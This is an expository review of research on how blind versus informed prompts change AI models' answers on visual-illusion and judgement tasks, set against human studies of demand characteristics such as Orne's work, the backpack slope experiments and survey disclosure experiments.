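# Telling an AI model what a test is for: effects on measured perception and judgement

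## Blind and informed tests of AI models

Psychologists study perception and judgement with short, standard tasks, such as comparing two lines or estimating an unfamiliar quantity. Researchers now give many of the same tasks to AI models and compare the models' answers with people's. The text that accompanies a task may also include the test's name, what it measures or what the researcher will do with the result, and this may affect the model's answers.

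The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length that end in arrowheads, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines look unequal to most people. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed several models this figure and asked, "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" He also showed it with the same question preceded by "In the following visual illusion". The plain question is a blind prompt, which gives the task without revealing what the researcher is studying. The longer version is an informed prompt, because it identifies the picture as one of a well-known class of test figures.

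The difference matters when researchers compare the model's score with a human score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 people pick the line that looks longer. A model picks it in 40% of its answers to the blind prompt and in 80% of its answers to the informed one. A researcher who used only the informed prompt could report that the model is as susceptible to the illusion as people are. But the people saw only the figure and the plain question, so the match may come more from five words in the prompt than from how the model handles the picture.

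### Probes, prompts and percentages

A probe is a short task, such as comparing two lines or choosing between two gambles, meant to reveal one ability or tendency. The researcher delivers it in a prompt, the input the model responds to. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a black box that takes in a string of text and puts out a text response.

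A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. Conversational models of this type turn the image into tokens, small units of data like those that stand for pieces of words, and feed them to a language model together with the question, as Kang, Wang and colleagues explain in *HumanVQA* (2026). The language model therefore processes the picture of the lines and the phrase "visual illusion" together, so the phrase can change the answer even when the image stays the same.

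Many interfaces divide the prompt into a user's message and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Anthropic uses a system prompt in its Claude apps to supply the current date and to encourage habits such as formatting code in a particular way. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to these instructions do not apply to the API, which other programs use to call the model. Researchers who use an API can write their own system prompt. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, used a single sentence: "Answer with exactly one word from the options given". Information about a test can go in either part of the prompt. Ullman put his five words directly before the question, while Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, put the name of the experiment in the system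 prompt.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are, and most of the experiments on informed prompts set it well above zero and repeat each prompt many times. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a model whether a customer would buy a given grocery product at a given price, drew 50 answers and took the share of "purchase" answers as the probability of purchase. Watanabe used 300 images and three paraphrases of the question, and asked each paraphrase about each image 16 times, always in a new conversation so that no answer could influence the next. This produced 14,400 answers for each level of information and each model setting.

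Percentages of this kind carry sampling error. For *n* independent answers and a true rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). At a rate of one half, this is about 7 percentage points for 50 answers and about 4 points for 160, so a gap of a few points between a blind and an informed prompt may be due to chance. More repeats reduce this error, but they do not rule out that a paraphrase of the same sentence might have a different effect. For this reason, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend batteries of varied prompts for every task.

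Percentages also measure different things in people and models. When 60% of people choose an option, the figure usually reflects a split between individuals, each of whom may be quite consistent, whereas a model that chooses it in 60% of draws has answered the same question inconsistently.

### What a prompt can reveal

Researchers use several terms for informed prompts. Bose calls them "named", Gui and Toubia call them "unblinded", and a third group, working on financial texts, calls them "goal-aware". These terms are not synonyms, because the prompts give the model different information.

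A prompt can name the test. Bose tells the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In that experiment, a person judges the length of lines after several others, who secretly work with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. The name includes no facts about the lines or advice on how to answer, so it can only have an effect through what the model already associates with it.

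The aim of a test is the tendency it is meant to measure. For another task, Bose's prompt includes the phrase "a study on anchoring bias". Anchoring is the influence of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate, and a participant who knows the study is about this can exaggerate the influence or resist it. The phrase gives both the name and the aim, since "anchoring bias" is also the textbook term. A sentence such as "we want to know whether earlier numbers influence estimates" would state the aim without the term.

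Information about the design describes how the researcher produced the case at hand and what the other cases look like. Gui and Toubia's informed prompt explains that the price of the product is "randomly and uniformly drawn" from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the randomisation. In an ordinary shop a high price hints at an expensive neighbourhood or costly rival brands. A price drawn at random hints at nothing, so the sentence changes what can reasonably be inferred from the same number. (The prompt also gives the model a new role, from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, which makes it two changes at once.)

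A prompt can also include how the result will be used. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, gave a model the transcript of an earnings call, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors, and asked it to score business sentiment between −1 and 1. In their goal-aware prompt, they added one sentence telling the model that the score would later be a variable in a regression predicting the company's monthly stock returns. This sentence does not change the definition of sentiment, but it gives the model a reason to prefer a number that forecasts returns over one that describes the tone of the call.

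Watanabe's experiment contains clear examples of the remaining kinds. One prompt is a warning not to be fooled by appearances. It recommends a way of answering and implies that the obvious answer is wrong, without giving the right one. Another prompt includes the correct answer: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" The model doesn't need to work out the lengths and only has to report how the lines look. A companion prompt includes the false statement that the bottom line is slightly longer, which helps show whether a model simply repeats what it is told.

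All of these additions leave the question unchanged, but Watanabe also changed the question, from "Which line looks longer?" to "Which line is actually longer?" When the lines are equal, the correct answer to the second question is "same", but a person who experiences the illusion answers the first truthfully by naming one of the lines. A model that answers "top" to the first and "same" to the second may therefore have answered both correctly without changing its judgement.

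Ullman's wording, "Which is longer", fits both readings, so the words "In the following visual illusion" might give the model information about the figure or suggest which reading the researcher intends. A single pair of prompts is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### Published experiments in the training text

A person who sits down in a laboratory may never have heard of Solomon Asch. Language models are a "strange kind of test subject", in Bose's phrase, because the text used to train them contains detailed descriptions of the very experiments that researchers run on them, expected results included. The same holds for pictures. The famous illusion figures are part of the training data, Watanabe points out, together with their explanations. A model that calls one Müller-Lyer line longer may have processed the line as longer, or it may have matched the figure to a familiar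 description and produced the usual report. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put the problem into the title of their paper, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*

Direct evidence that models know published tests comes from questionnaires, which are closely related to these experiments. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, took four widely used inventories of personality, values and moral views, hid the most informative word of each item and had 21 models fill the gap. GPT-5 restored the exact word in 79% of items and the average model in 39%. Models were much worse at recalling whole sentences. The average model, given a questionnaire's name and an item's number, produced text no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been. Nearly all the models could match items to the traits they measure, but this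 is weaker evidence of familiarity than it seems, since anyone who knows what "reserved" means can connect it with extraversion. Familiarity varies between models and need not be word for word.

A model's familiarity with a test undermines the test even when the prompt is blind. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, lists this as a threat to validity because the model recognises the test items and its answers no longer measure the trait or ability in question. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise the many studies that copy tasks word for word from psychology papers, and ask for new wordings, characters and orders of events.

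Small edits to a well-known test may not make it new to a model. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, gives the example of a famous test sentence about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase. If the experimenter replaces "trophy" with "prize", a model may still answer correctly by associating the new word with the old one. Bose goes further and pairs each canonical version, the textbook form of an experiment, with a counterfactual version that has the same structure but invented content, such as strings of made-up symbols in place of lines. Even then, nobody can confirm that the content is new to the model unless the developer lets others inspect the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely do.

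Naming an experiment is a different treatment for a model than for most people. "Asch conformity experiment" means little to a participant who has never taken a psychology course, but the same words may lead a model to draw on the procedure, the typical result and decades of commentary. A model may also recognize a famous figure with no help from the wording, so "blind" describes the prompt and not what the model knows.

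### Blinding, demand characteristics and the human baseline

Blinding means withholding information from participants, such as the design of an experiment or the hypothesis behind it. Gui and Toubia describe a taste test of Coca-Cola and Pepsi in which people try both drinks without knowing which is which, what the researchers expect, the order of the drinks or how many samples will follow. Researchers could disclose each of these facts separately, so blinding comes in degrees. Blinding also keeps the situation close to everyday life, where people buy things without first being told a hypothesis.

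The main reason for blind testing is a problem that the psychologist Martin Orne described in 1962. As *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) summarises it, participants may work out what a study is about and change their behaviour to match what they think the researcher wants. The cues that let them guess are called demand characteristics. Researchers disagree about how often people act on such guesses, but the concern has shaped the design of experiments for decades.

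During pilot runs for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a study of GPT-4o's attitudes to Vladimir Putin, the experimenters began to suspect that the model was inferring their view of Putin from an earlier task and answering later questions accordingly. They added a line that said the questions were a new task and asked for the model's "true perceptions". That line also gave the model information about the test, so it too could have affected the answers.

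A human baseline is people's results on the same or a similar task, against which the model's results are compared. Kang and colleagues recruited participants to answer the same questions about the same images as the models. Bose took one figure per experiment from the original studies or later reviews of them, such as about 37% conformity for Asch's experiment. Watanabe collected no human data and relied on the direction of each illusion reported in the perception literature. This indicates which line people would pick, but not how many would pick it.

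In every case the human score depends on what the participants saw and knew. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering and found no human baseline in 52 of them. Only one of the papers mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, but readers cannot reconstruct the conditions from the papers, so they cannot compare the human scores precisely with a model's.

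Asch's participants did not know that the others in the room were working for the experimenter. Bose's informed prompt includes the experiment's name, which reveals the deception to anyone who knows the experiment. A conformity rate obtained with that prompt and the 37% from the human studies were therefore measured under different conditions, even if the two numbers match.

Ivanova's rule is to test people and models under the same conditions by default. If people need instructions to do well, the model should receive them too, and researchers should justify and report any departure. Gui and Toubia reject part of this rule when a model stands in for human customers. A human participant's circumstances, such as their budget and local shop, stay the same whatever price appears on the screen. A simulated customer has only the details in the prompt, and the model fills in the rest, possibly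 differently for each price. Gui and Toubia therefore argue that identical wording can give the person and the model different tasks, and that the model may need to be told about the experiment's design to face the same task as a person who doesn't know it.

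## What happens when human participants know the purpose

Human baselines usually come from people who did not know what the study was about. If knowing the purpose doesn't change people's answers, the same baseline also applies to informed people, and a model whose answers change substantially with the prompt differs from people in that respect. Several experiments have measured the effects of knowing the purpose, and the results differ between perception and judgement, and between telling people what a study expects and asking them to help.

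### Orne's "good subject"

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, began with how readily people obey an experimenter. When he asked acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour for five push-ups, they were amazed and wanted to know why. Given the same request, people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" His group then looked for a task that participants would refuse. They gave each person some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, took away the person's watch and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. These were informal pilots with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate the compliance but do not measure it.

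Orne attributed this to participants sharing the researcher's hope that the study will succeed. Many asked afterwards, "Did I ruin the experiment?" A participant who wants to be a "good subject" therefore tries to support the hypothesis, largely without consciously intending to. The demand characteristics that reveal the hypothesis include campus rumours, the recruitment notice and the procedure itself. If the same test comes before and after a treatment, participants can easily guess that the researcher expects a change.

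To test the idea, Orne's group staged a sensory deprivation experiment without any deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button. The ten controls had no button, and the experimenter told them they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of these differences met his lenient 10% significance threshold, but a test on all the measures combined gave *p* = 0.001.

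Orne suspected that cues have the most effect when they convey a study's purpose "effectively but not obviously". Participants who become fully aware of what the researcher expects may try so hard to be honest that their answers shift the other way. On this view, stating the hypothesis plainly in a prompt could have less effect than hinting at it, or the opposite effect.

### Visual illusions and knowledge of the truth

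A person can measure both lines of the Müller-Lyer figure, find them equal and still see one as longer. In 1999 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that an early stage of vision works without drawing on what the person knows or wants, a property he called "cognitive impenetrability". On his account, knowledge can direct attention before this stage and change what the person concludes after it, but does not affect the processing in between. Measuring the lines therefore changes the person's answer to the physical question (which line is actually longer) but not to the appearance question (which line looks longer).

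Many experiments seem to contradict this by reporting that desires, emotions or physical effort alter what people see. In 2016 the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that such findings usually have another explanation. In some experiments the participants' judgement may have changed rather than their vision, and in others they may have guessed the hypothesis.

### The backpack experiments

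In one of the contested findings, the psychologist Dennis Proffitt and his co-workers reported that hills look steeper and distances longer to people wearing a heavy backpack. They proposed that conscious vision takes account of the effort of climbing or walking. Durgin, Ruff and Russell (2012) point out in *Constant Enough* that the evidence on hills came from comparing psychology students in backpacks with passers-by from an earlier study, not from a true experiment.

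Durgin and his co-authors ran the missing experiment in virtual reality. Thirty female students wearing a headset estimated the slopes of hills of 7 to 28 degrees. Ten wore no backpack. Ten wore an 11.3 kg pack but were not told why, and could see dumbbell weights nearby. The last ten carried the same weight, but the experimenter told them the pack held video equipment for the headset, which was partly true.

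| Condition | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| No backpack | 29.3° |
| Backpack, explained as equipment | 28.5° |
| Backpack, unexplained | 36.7° |

The true average was 17.5 degrees, so all three groups overestimated, as people normally do with hills. The two backpack groups gave reliably different estimates (*p* = 0.019) although they carried the same load. When participants instead tilted an unseen board by hand to match the slope, the three groups did not differ.

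Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Who Is Being Deceived?*, used a different cover story, telling participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity, and afterwards asked them what they thought it was for. The highest estimates of steepness came from participants who guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their perception and also said that it had. Participants who believed the cover story gave estimates no different from those of people without a backpack. Durgin and colleagues see the self-reports as a further sign that vision had not changed, because someone to whom a hill looks steeper has no way of knowing that the backpack is responsible.

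Participants in these studies could guess the hypothesis from the unexplained backpack without being told it. When the researchers described a similar experiment on distance to 31 students, 20 said the backpack should affect the estimates, and 16 of those said it should increase them. *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort* reports a smaller survey in which nine of 14 students gave the correct direction.

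Researchers still dispute whether effort affects vision. Durgin later studied blood sugar using a real outdoor hill, and again concluded that social cues, such as an explicit requirement to wear a backpack, may be mainly responsible for the apparent effect of effort. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* reports several null results for effort on distance estimates, all from experiments with a cover story. In contrast, the review *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see* pooled five studies and found that people who had taken glucose gave lower estimates than people who had taken a placebo for shallow hills, but not for steep ones.

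### What people see and what they report

In the backpack experiments, the reports changed while what people saw apparently did not. Reports can also stay the same when what people see changes. Durgin and colleagues had noticed that a hill of about 20 degrees looked to them like 40 degrees with both eyes open and 60 to 70 degrees with one eye closed. They asked 26 people to judge one hill with one eye and a similar hill with both, and told them in writing and aloud to report how steep the hills looked, not how steep they believed them to be. The average estimates were 45.7 and 42.8 degrees, which is not a reliable difference. One student remarked on leaving, "It's a really big effect isn't it!", although the student's two estimates were only 5 degrees apart.

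The researchers concluded that people had adjusted their numbers to avoid looking foolish. They looked for the effect in each person's first judgement, when there was no earlier answer to match. People now tilted the board by hand to 33.3 degrees with one eye and 27.2 with both (*p* = 0.027, one-tailed). Their spoken estimates differed by about 8 degrees, but not reliably. This is modest evidence, and the case for a large visual effect rests partly on the researchers' own impressions. It does show that people told to report appearances may not do so.

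A change in answers therefore does not by itself prove a change in perception. Comparing the unexplained backpack with the explained one was informative because the load stayed the same while its apparent purpose changed. Even then, people whose answers follow a cue may be truthfully reporting what they experienced. Some psychologists argue that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences, such as the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel sensations in a fake hand.

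### Experiments that reveal the hypothesis on purpose

In several large experiments on judgement, researchers have told participants the hypothesis directly. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known designs from political science and related fields with more than 12,000 online respondents. In one design, people chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. A random part of the sample read only the instructions for this task. Others also read that the study was about the outlet's influence, or read the full hypothesis, that people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another survey, some respondents read the opposite hypothesis with a plausible reason for it.

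Mummolo and Peterson measured how much this information changed the effect that each experiment was designed to find. Let *Y* be the answer, *T* = 1 the experimental treatment (such as a friendly outlet) and *I* = 1 the disclosure of the hypothesis. The quantity is then

*D* = [E(*Y* | *I*=1, *T*=1) − E(*Y* | *I*=1, *T*=0)] − [E(*Y* | *I*=0, *T*=1) − E(*Y* | *I*=0, *T*=0)].

If participants help the researcher, *D* should be in the direction of the hypothesis. In almost every comparison, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the one borderline exception, respondents who knew the hypothesis about news outlets were less likely to confirm it, as Orne would have predicted for an obvious purpose. A second survey with the same design did not replicate this result.

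The researchers then offered some respondents a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. In one experiment, respondents said whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied whether the country was described as a democracy. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where many people take surveys regularly, the bonus increased the effect of the word "democracy" by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, the increase was 5 points and only borderline significant. Respondents from a commercial survey panel did not react to the bonus.

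Inattention may explain part of the null result. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises this objection, and Mummolo and Peterson's checks partly support it. Without any disclosure, 33% of respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, the explicit statement raised this share by only 14 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. If only one respondent in five takes in the statement, a 10-point effect on those people appears as a 2-point effect in the whole sample. Mummolo and Peterson accept that inattention may protect surveys from demand effects. This is reassuring for survey researchers, but it makes the null result weaker evidence about participants who have read and understood the statement.

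*D* is also too narrow for comparing people with a model. Many human baselines are single rates, and disclosure can change these without changing *D*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment raises agreement from 30% to 50% without disclosure and from 40% to 60% with it. The effect is 20 points either way, so *D* is zero, but disclosure has raised both rates by 10 points.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured such shifts directly. About 19,000 people each completed one of 11 standard tasks from economics, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. The experimenters pushed some participants towards a high answer and others towards a low one, then compared the averages. In the investment task, the weak wording was "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally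 would. The strong wording was "You will do us a favor if you" invest more.

The two groups that received opposite weak statements differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not significant. With the strong wording, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. When people divided money with a stranger, the group that the experimenters pushed towards a low answer gave 17% less than the other group with the weak wording and 42% less with the strong wording.

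Both wordings changed participants' beliefs about the researchers' aim by similar amounts. The extra effect of the strong wording therefore probably comes from the request rather than from better knowledge of the purpose, although the researchers recorded only the direction of people's beliefs, not how confident they were. In a further experiment, people did the same task before and after reading the strong wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change their answer and 5% moved the opposite way, so Orne's reversal was rare, at least when the experimenter asked for a favour.

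*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. There is at least one clear exception. People tend to give more to a single identified victim than to a statistical group, but this tendency disappeared in a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, which the review cites, once the experimenter had told participants about it. Unlike a bare statement such as "we expect you to invest more", a description of a bias may give people a reason to correct their answers.

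### Predictions for perception and judgement tasks

A person who learns the name of a strong illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer figure, or the true lengths of its lines should still say that one line looks longer, but should answer "same" when asked about the physical lengths. If informed people also began to say that the lines look the same, they would probably be reading the question differently or trying to be right. Open-ended estimates leave more room for such adjustment. Slope estimates were about 8 degrees, or 29%, higher when people wore a backpack without an explanation than when they carried the same load with a cover story. Models that learn the truth about an illusion from the prompt can be compared with these predictions for people.

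For judgement, the results of de Quidt and his co-authors can be roughly converted into percentage points. A yes-or-no answer that people give about half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 0.13 standard deviations correspond to 6 or 7 points and 0.6 to about 30. Both figures compare people pushed in one direction with people pushed in the other, so a single statement compared with none should usually have a smaller effect. A sentence that only states the expected result should therefore move people's answers by a few points. A request or a payment can move them much further, and explaining a bias may remove the bias altogether.

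None of these experiments told participants about a deception like the one in Asch's experiment. Telling them would change the task itself, because the actors' answers would no longer be evidence about the lines. It is also uncertain how many participants in the original studies were fully deceived. Orne describes a "pact of ignorance" in which the experimenter does not want to discard data and the participant does not want to spoil the study, so neither looks closely at what the participant had guessed.

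## Two opposite hints about visual illusions

A prompt can encourage a model to use what it knows about illusions or discourage it from doing so. Ullman's phrase "In the following visual illusion" encourages it, while Sun and colleagues' system prompt discourages it by telling the model to judge only what is visible. Each hint greatly changed the answers of leading models, but nobody has tested either hint on people. It is also hard to tell from the scores whether a model judged the picture differently or only switched to another answer.

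### Pictures that only resemble illusions

Ullman ran his experiment in December 2024, on models that are now several generations old. He chose ten well-known figures, including the Müller-Lyer lines, the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and the Ebbinghaus figure, in which two equal circles look unequal because the circles around them differ in size. For each figure he made a counterpart that looks similar but contains no illusion. The Müller-Lyer counterpart has lines of very different lengths, the Ebbinghaus counterpart has circles that really differ in size, and the duck-rabbit counterpart shows only a duck. Ullman calls these pictures "illusion-illusions" because a system that reports an illusion in them is mistaken.

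He also drew simpler control images for all but one of the figures, to check basic skills. A model that calls any two lines equal would fail the Müller-Lyer counterpart for a reason unrelated to illusions.

Ullman scored each answer 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 otherwise. For the counterparts and controls, the matching answer was the truth. For a genuine illusion, a model scored 1 if it either reported the false appearance ("the red circle is bigger") or explained the illusion ("the red circle seems bigger, but in fact they are the same"). Ullman describes this rule as lenient. It gives the same score to a model that is fooled and a model that recognises the illusion.

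In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked models whether two objects were the same, first in a plain image and then in an illusion image. They counted "same" followed by "different" as humanlike, and "same" both times as seeing no illusion. They excluded cases where the model failed on the plain image.

With the blind prompt, Ullman's three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) did well on the genuine illusions but also reported most of the counterparts as illusions. With the five words added, they reported all or nearly all of the counterparts as illusions, and their scores on the control images fell steeply. The added words hardly affected the other five models (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5), but Ullman doesn't credit them with better vision. Their scores were close to 0.5, the average a model would get by giving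 the same answer for every picture.

With only ten counterparts, one answer changes a model's score by 10 percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. However, the scores of the three leading models dropped by much more than 10 points.

### The same false hint given to people

The five added words are false for the counterparts and the controls. A reader who believes them can reason correctly to a wrong answer: things in an illusion are not as they look, these lines look different, so they must be equal. A model may make this error because the words cue the textbook explanation, or because it accepts the user's claim. Results from Ullman's informed prompt can't distinguish these causes. His blind prompt gives better evidence that models rely on remembered figures, because the models brought up the illusion without being told of one.

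Ullman did not test any people. He writes that people would "by definition" average 1 on all three kinds of picture, and that it "stretches credulity" to call the models' failures human-like. He allows that someone who knows the checker-shadow illusion, in which two equally bright squares look different, might glance at its counterpart and say that the squares are equal. He thinks that person would feel misled after looking more closely.

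Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested part of this assumption. They drew genuine illusions, fake ones like Ullman's, and control images, and showed a selection to 52 people. People and models received the same instructions, which separated the question about physical features from the one about appearance. For every fake illusion and control image, the most common human answer was the intended one.

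People were less predictable on the genuine illusions. The researchers dropped their version of the Ponzo figure, in which two equal lines normally look unequal, because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference. For the remaining genuine illusions, the most common human answers were right about both the appearance and the physical facts in 62.5% of cases. In the rest, people were wrong about the physical facts, often in colour illusions.

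The models had trouble with the fake illusions even though no prompt called them illusions. For each model, Shinozaki and colleagues looked at the fakes whose genuine versions it had answered correctly on both questions. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14.3% of these fakes and Claude 3.5 for none. Typically, the model correctly said that one circle looked bigger, then wrongly said that the circles were the same size. On the matching control images, which had no inducing elements, GPT-4o's score rose to 52.4% but Claude 3.5's only to 11.8%. Much of Claude's failure may therefore come from a general tendency to call two things equal.

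These participants never read that a fake illusion was an illusion, so how people would respond to Ullman's informed prompt is still unknown, and they may not score perfectly. Asch's participants often went along with plainly false answers about lines, though they were under social pressure, not reading a caption. The experiments on experimenter demand are also an imperfect guide, because participants were told what the researcher expected, not what the picture contained.

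In the missing experiment, researchers would show people the plainly unequal lines with and without the five words, and ask how the lines look and how long they are. If people ignored the words, the models' collapse would be a real difference from human behaviour, but if many people answered that the lines were "probably the same", part of that difference would disappear.

### VI-Probe and the illusion multiplier

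In January 2026, Sun and colleagues published VI-Probe, a much larger set of pictures based on 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family.

An original image shows the classic illusion, with a question such as "Are the two orange circles the same size?" The correct answer is nearly always "yes". In an inverted image, the researchers have changed the size, length, brightness or angle of the compared parts by one of ten amounts, so that the correct answer flips. Both kinds of image also have control versions without the elements that cause the illusion.

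The researchers asked each question in two forms, "the same?" and "different?", and in the main comparisons counted an image as correct only if the model answered both correctly. A model that answers "yes" to everything therefore scores zero. But a model that always answers "yes" to "the same?" and "no" to "different?" scores 100% on the original images and 0% on the inverted ones.

GPT-5 came close to this pattern, answering 91.72% of the original illusions correctly and 4.45% of the inverted ones. Its answers were almost perfectly predictable, even though the average of 48% looks like guessing. On the control images, which have no arrowheads or surrounding circles, it scored 96.55% when the correct answer was the original one but missed nearly half of the changes after the inversion, scoring 52.24%.

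The illusion multiplier *R* takes this general weakness into account. It divides the gap between original and inverted illusions by the same gap on the controls:

*R* = |*A*(original illusion) − *A*(inverted illusion)| / (|*A*(original control) − *A*(inverted control)| + 0.001)

Here *A* is accuracy as a fraction, and the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, the gap is 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 percentage points on the illusions and 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 percentage points on the controls. Dividing the first gap by the second gives *R* = 1.97, so the gap is about twice as large when the inducing elements are present.

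Sun and colleagues interpret an *R* well above 1 as memory overriding vision, an *R* near 1 (such as Claude Opus 4.1's 1.01) as competition between the two, and an *R* below 1 as a sign of weak vision. This is a lot to conclude from one ratio, because models with similar ratios can behave very differently. GPT-5-Nano (*R* = 0.12) scored between 46% and 66% on all four kinds of image, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B (*R* = 0.13) scored 74% on the original controls, 11% on the inverted controls and under 25% on both kinds of illusion.

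*R* also does not reflect the direction of a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher on inverted illusions (50.66%) than on originals (45.52%), but the formula counts this the same as a drop of that size.

More direct evidence of recall comes from images that contain only the parts that induce the illusion. When the researchers showed GPT-5 the Müller-Lyer arrowheads without any lines and asked whether the lines were equal, it gave the stock answer every time. It did the same when shown the surrounding circles of the Ebbinghaus figure without the two central ones. These images contained nothing to compare, so the answer must have come from something other than the images.

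### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

Sun and colleagues then added a system prompt that begins, "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image". It tells the model to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, check the "equal" and "not equal" hypotheses against the picture, and choose the better fit. The prompt doesn't mention illusions, but it hints that the expected answer may be wrong.

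The researchers report the effect of this prompt for the 11 size illusions only. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Without the system prompt | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusions | 98.35 | 14.05 | −84.30 |
| Inverted illusions | 1.98 | 65.95 | +63.97 |
| Original controls | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Inverted controls | 59.92 | 65.37 | +5.45 |

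The changes are relative to the starting scores in this table. Subtracting 84.30 from 91.72 would be meaningless, because 91.72 is GPT-5's score on the originals of all 27 illusions.

Most of the other models moved in the same direction, but less far. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 21.49 points on the originals and gained 22.90 on the inverted images. Three of the smaller Qwen models gained on both:

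| Model | Change on originals | Change on inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +26.45 | +13.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.78 | +6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +2.48 | +1.57 |

Sun and colleagues explain that a leading model normally recognises the figure and retrieves the answer, but examines the picture when given the instruction. GPT-5's 65.95% on inverted images shows that it could see the differences all along. On this account, the three Qwen models remember the figures less well, so the instruction could help them without suppressing anything.

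Drawing alignment marks or measuring grids over the images had nearly the opposite effect. Most models improved on the original images and got worse on the inverted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the inverted size illusions fell from 41.07% to 23.22%. The researchers suspect that the marks, meant to make the comparison easier, strengthened the remembered answer.

### Better looking or a different default answer

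Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two cases apart, from response bias, which is a general tendency to favour one answer. A model that looks more carefully should score higher on the inverted images and the same on the originals. If it only changes its default answer from "same" to "different", its score rises on the inverted images but falls on the originals.

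Averaging the two scores helps separate these effects, because a model that always answers "same" and one that always answers "different" both average 50%. On the size illusions, GPT-5's average fell from 50.2% to 40.0% with the system prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.4%. None of the 15 models averaged above 55%, with or without the prompt. On these numbers, the instruction mainly changed which answer the models tended to give for illusion figures.

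GPT-5 still identified equal shapes as equal in every original control image, so it had not switched to answering "different" across the board. Its default changed only when the inducing elements were present. There are at least two possible explanations. GPT-5 may have recognised the figure and taken the instruction as a reason to reverse the usual answer. Or it may have compared the visible shapes, with the inducing elements distorting the comparison as they do for people.

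If the second explanation is right, the drop to 14.05% is partly a result of the scoring. The question "Are the two black lines of equal length?" is about physical length, but the system prompt asks for a judgement based on "direct visual perception". Someone who takes that instruction literally could reasonably answer that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are different. The prompt may have made the question closer to one about appearance, while the researchers still counted the physical answer as correct.

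People given the same instruction might also change their answers. Sun and colleagues collected human judgements of some images, but used them to find how strong a change must be for people to detect it about 95% of the time. These judgements show that the changes were visible, but they don't show how people respond to the system prompt.

A "same or different" question cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since the expected answer for the original figure is "different" under both. It would help to ask which line is longer and to swap the arrowheads between the lines, as Watanabe did in his later experiment with graded information. The scoring also makes GPT-5's failures on the originals hard to interpret, since they may include contradictory pairs, such as "yes" to both "same?" and "different?", as well as consistent judgements that the lines differ.

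For some other models, the control results suggest that the system prompt improved perception. With the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 15.62% to 55.70% on inverted controls and stayed at 100% on the originals. GPT-5-Mini's rose from 32.64% to 58.10% on inverted controls and fell only about 3 points on the originals. Both models detected many more real differences without often reporting false ones, at least in plain pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 21 points on inverted controls but lost 33 on the originals, which looks more like a general shift towards answering "different".

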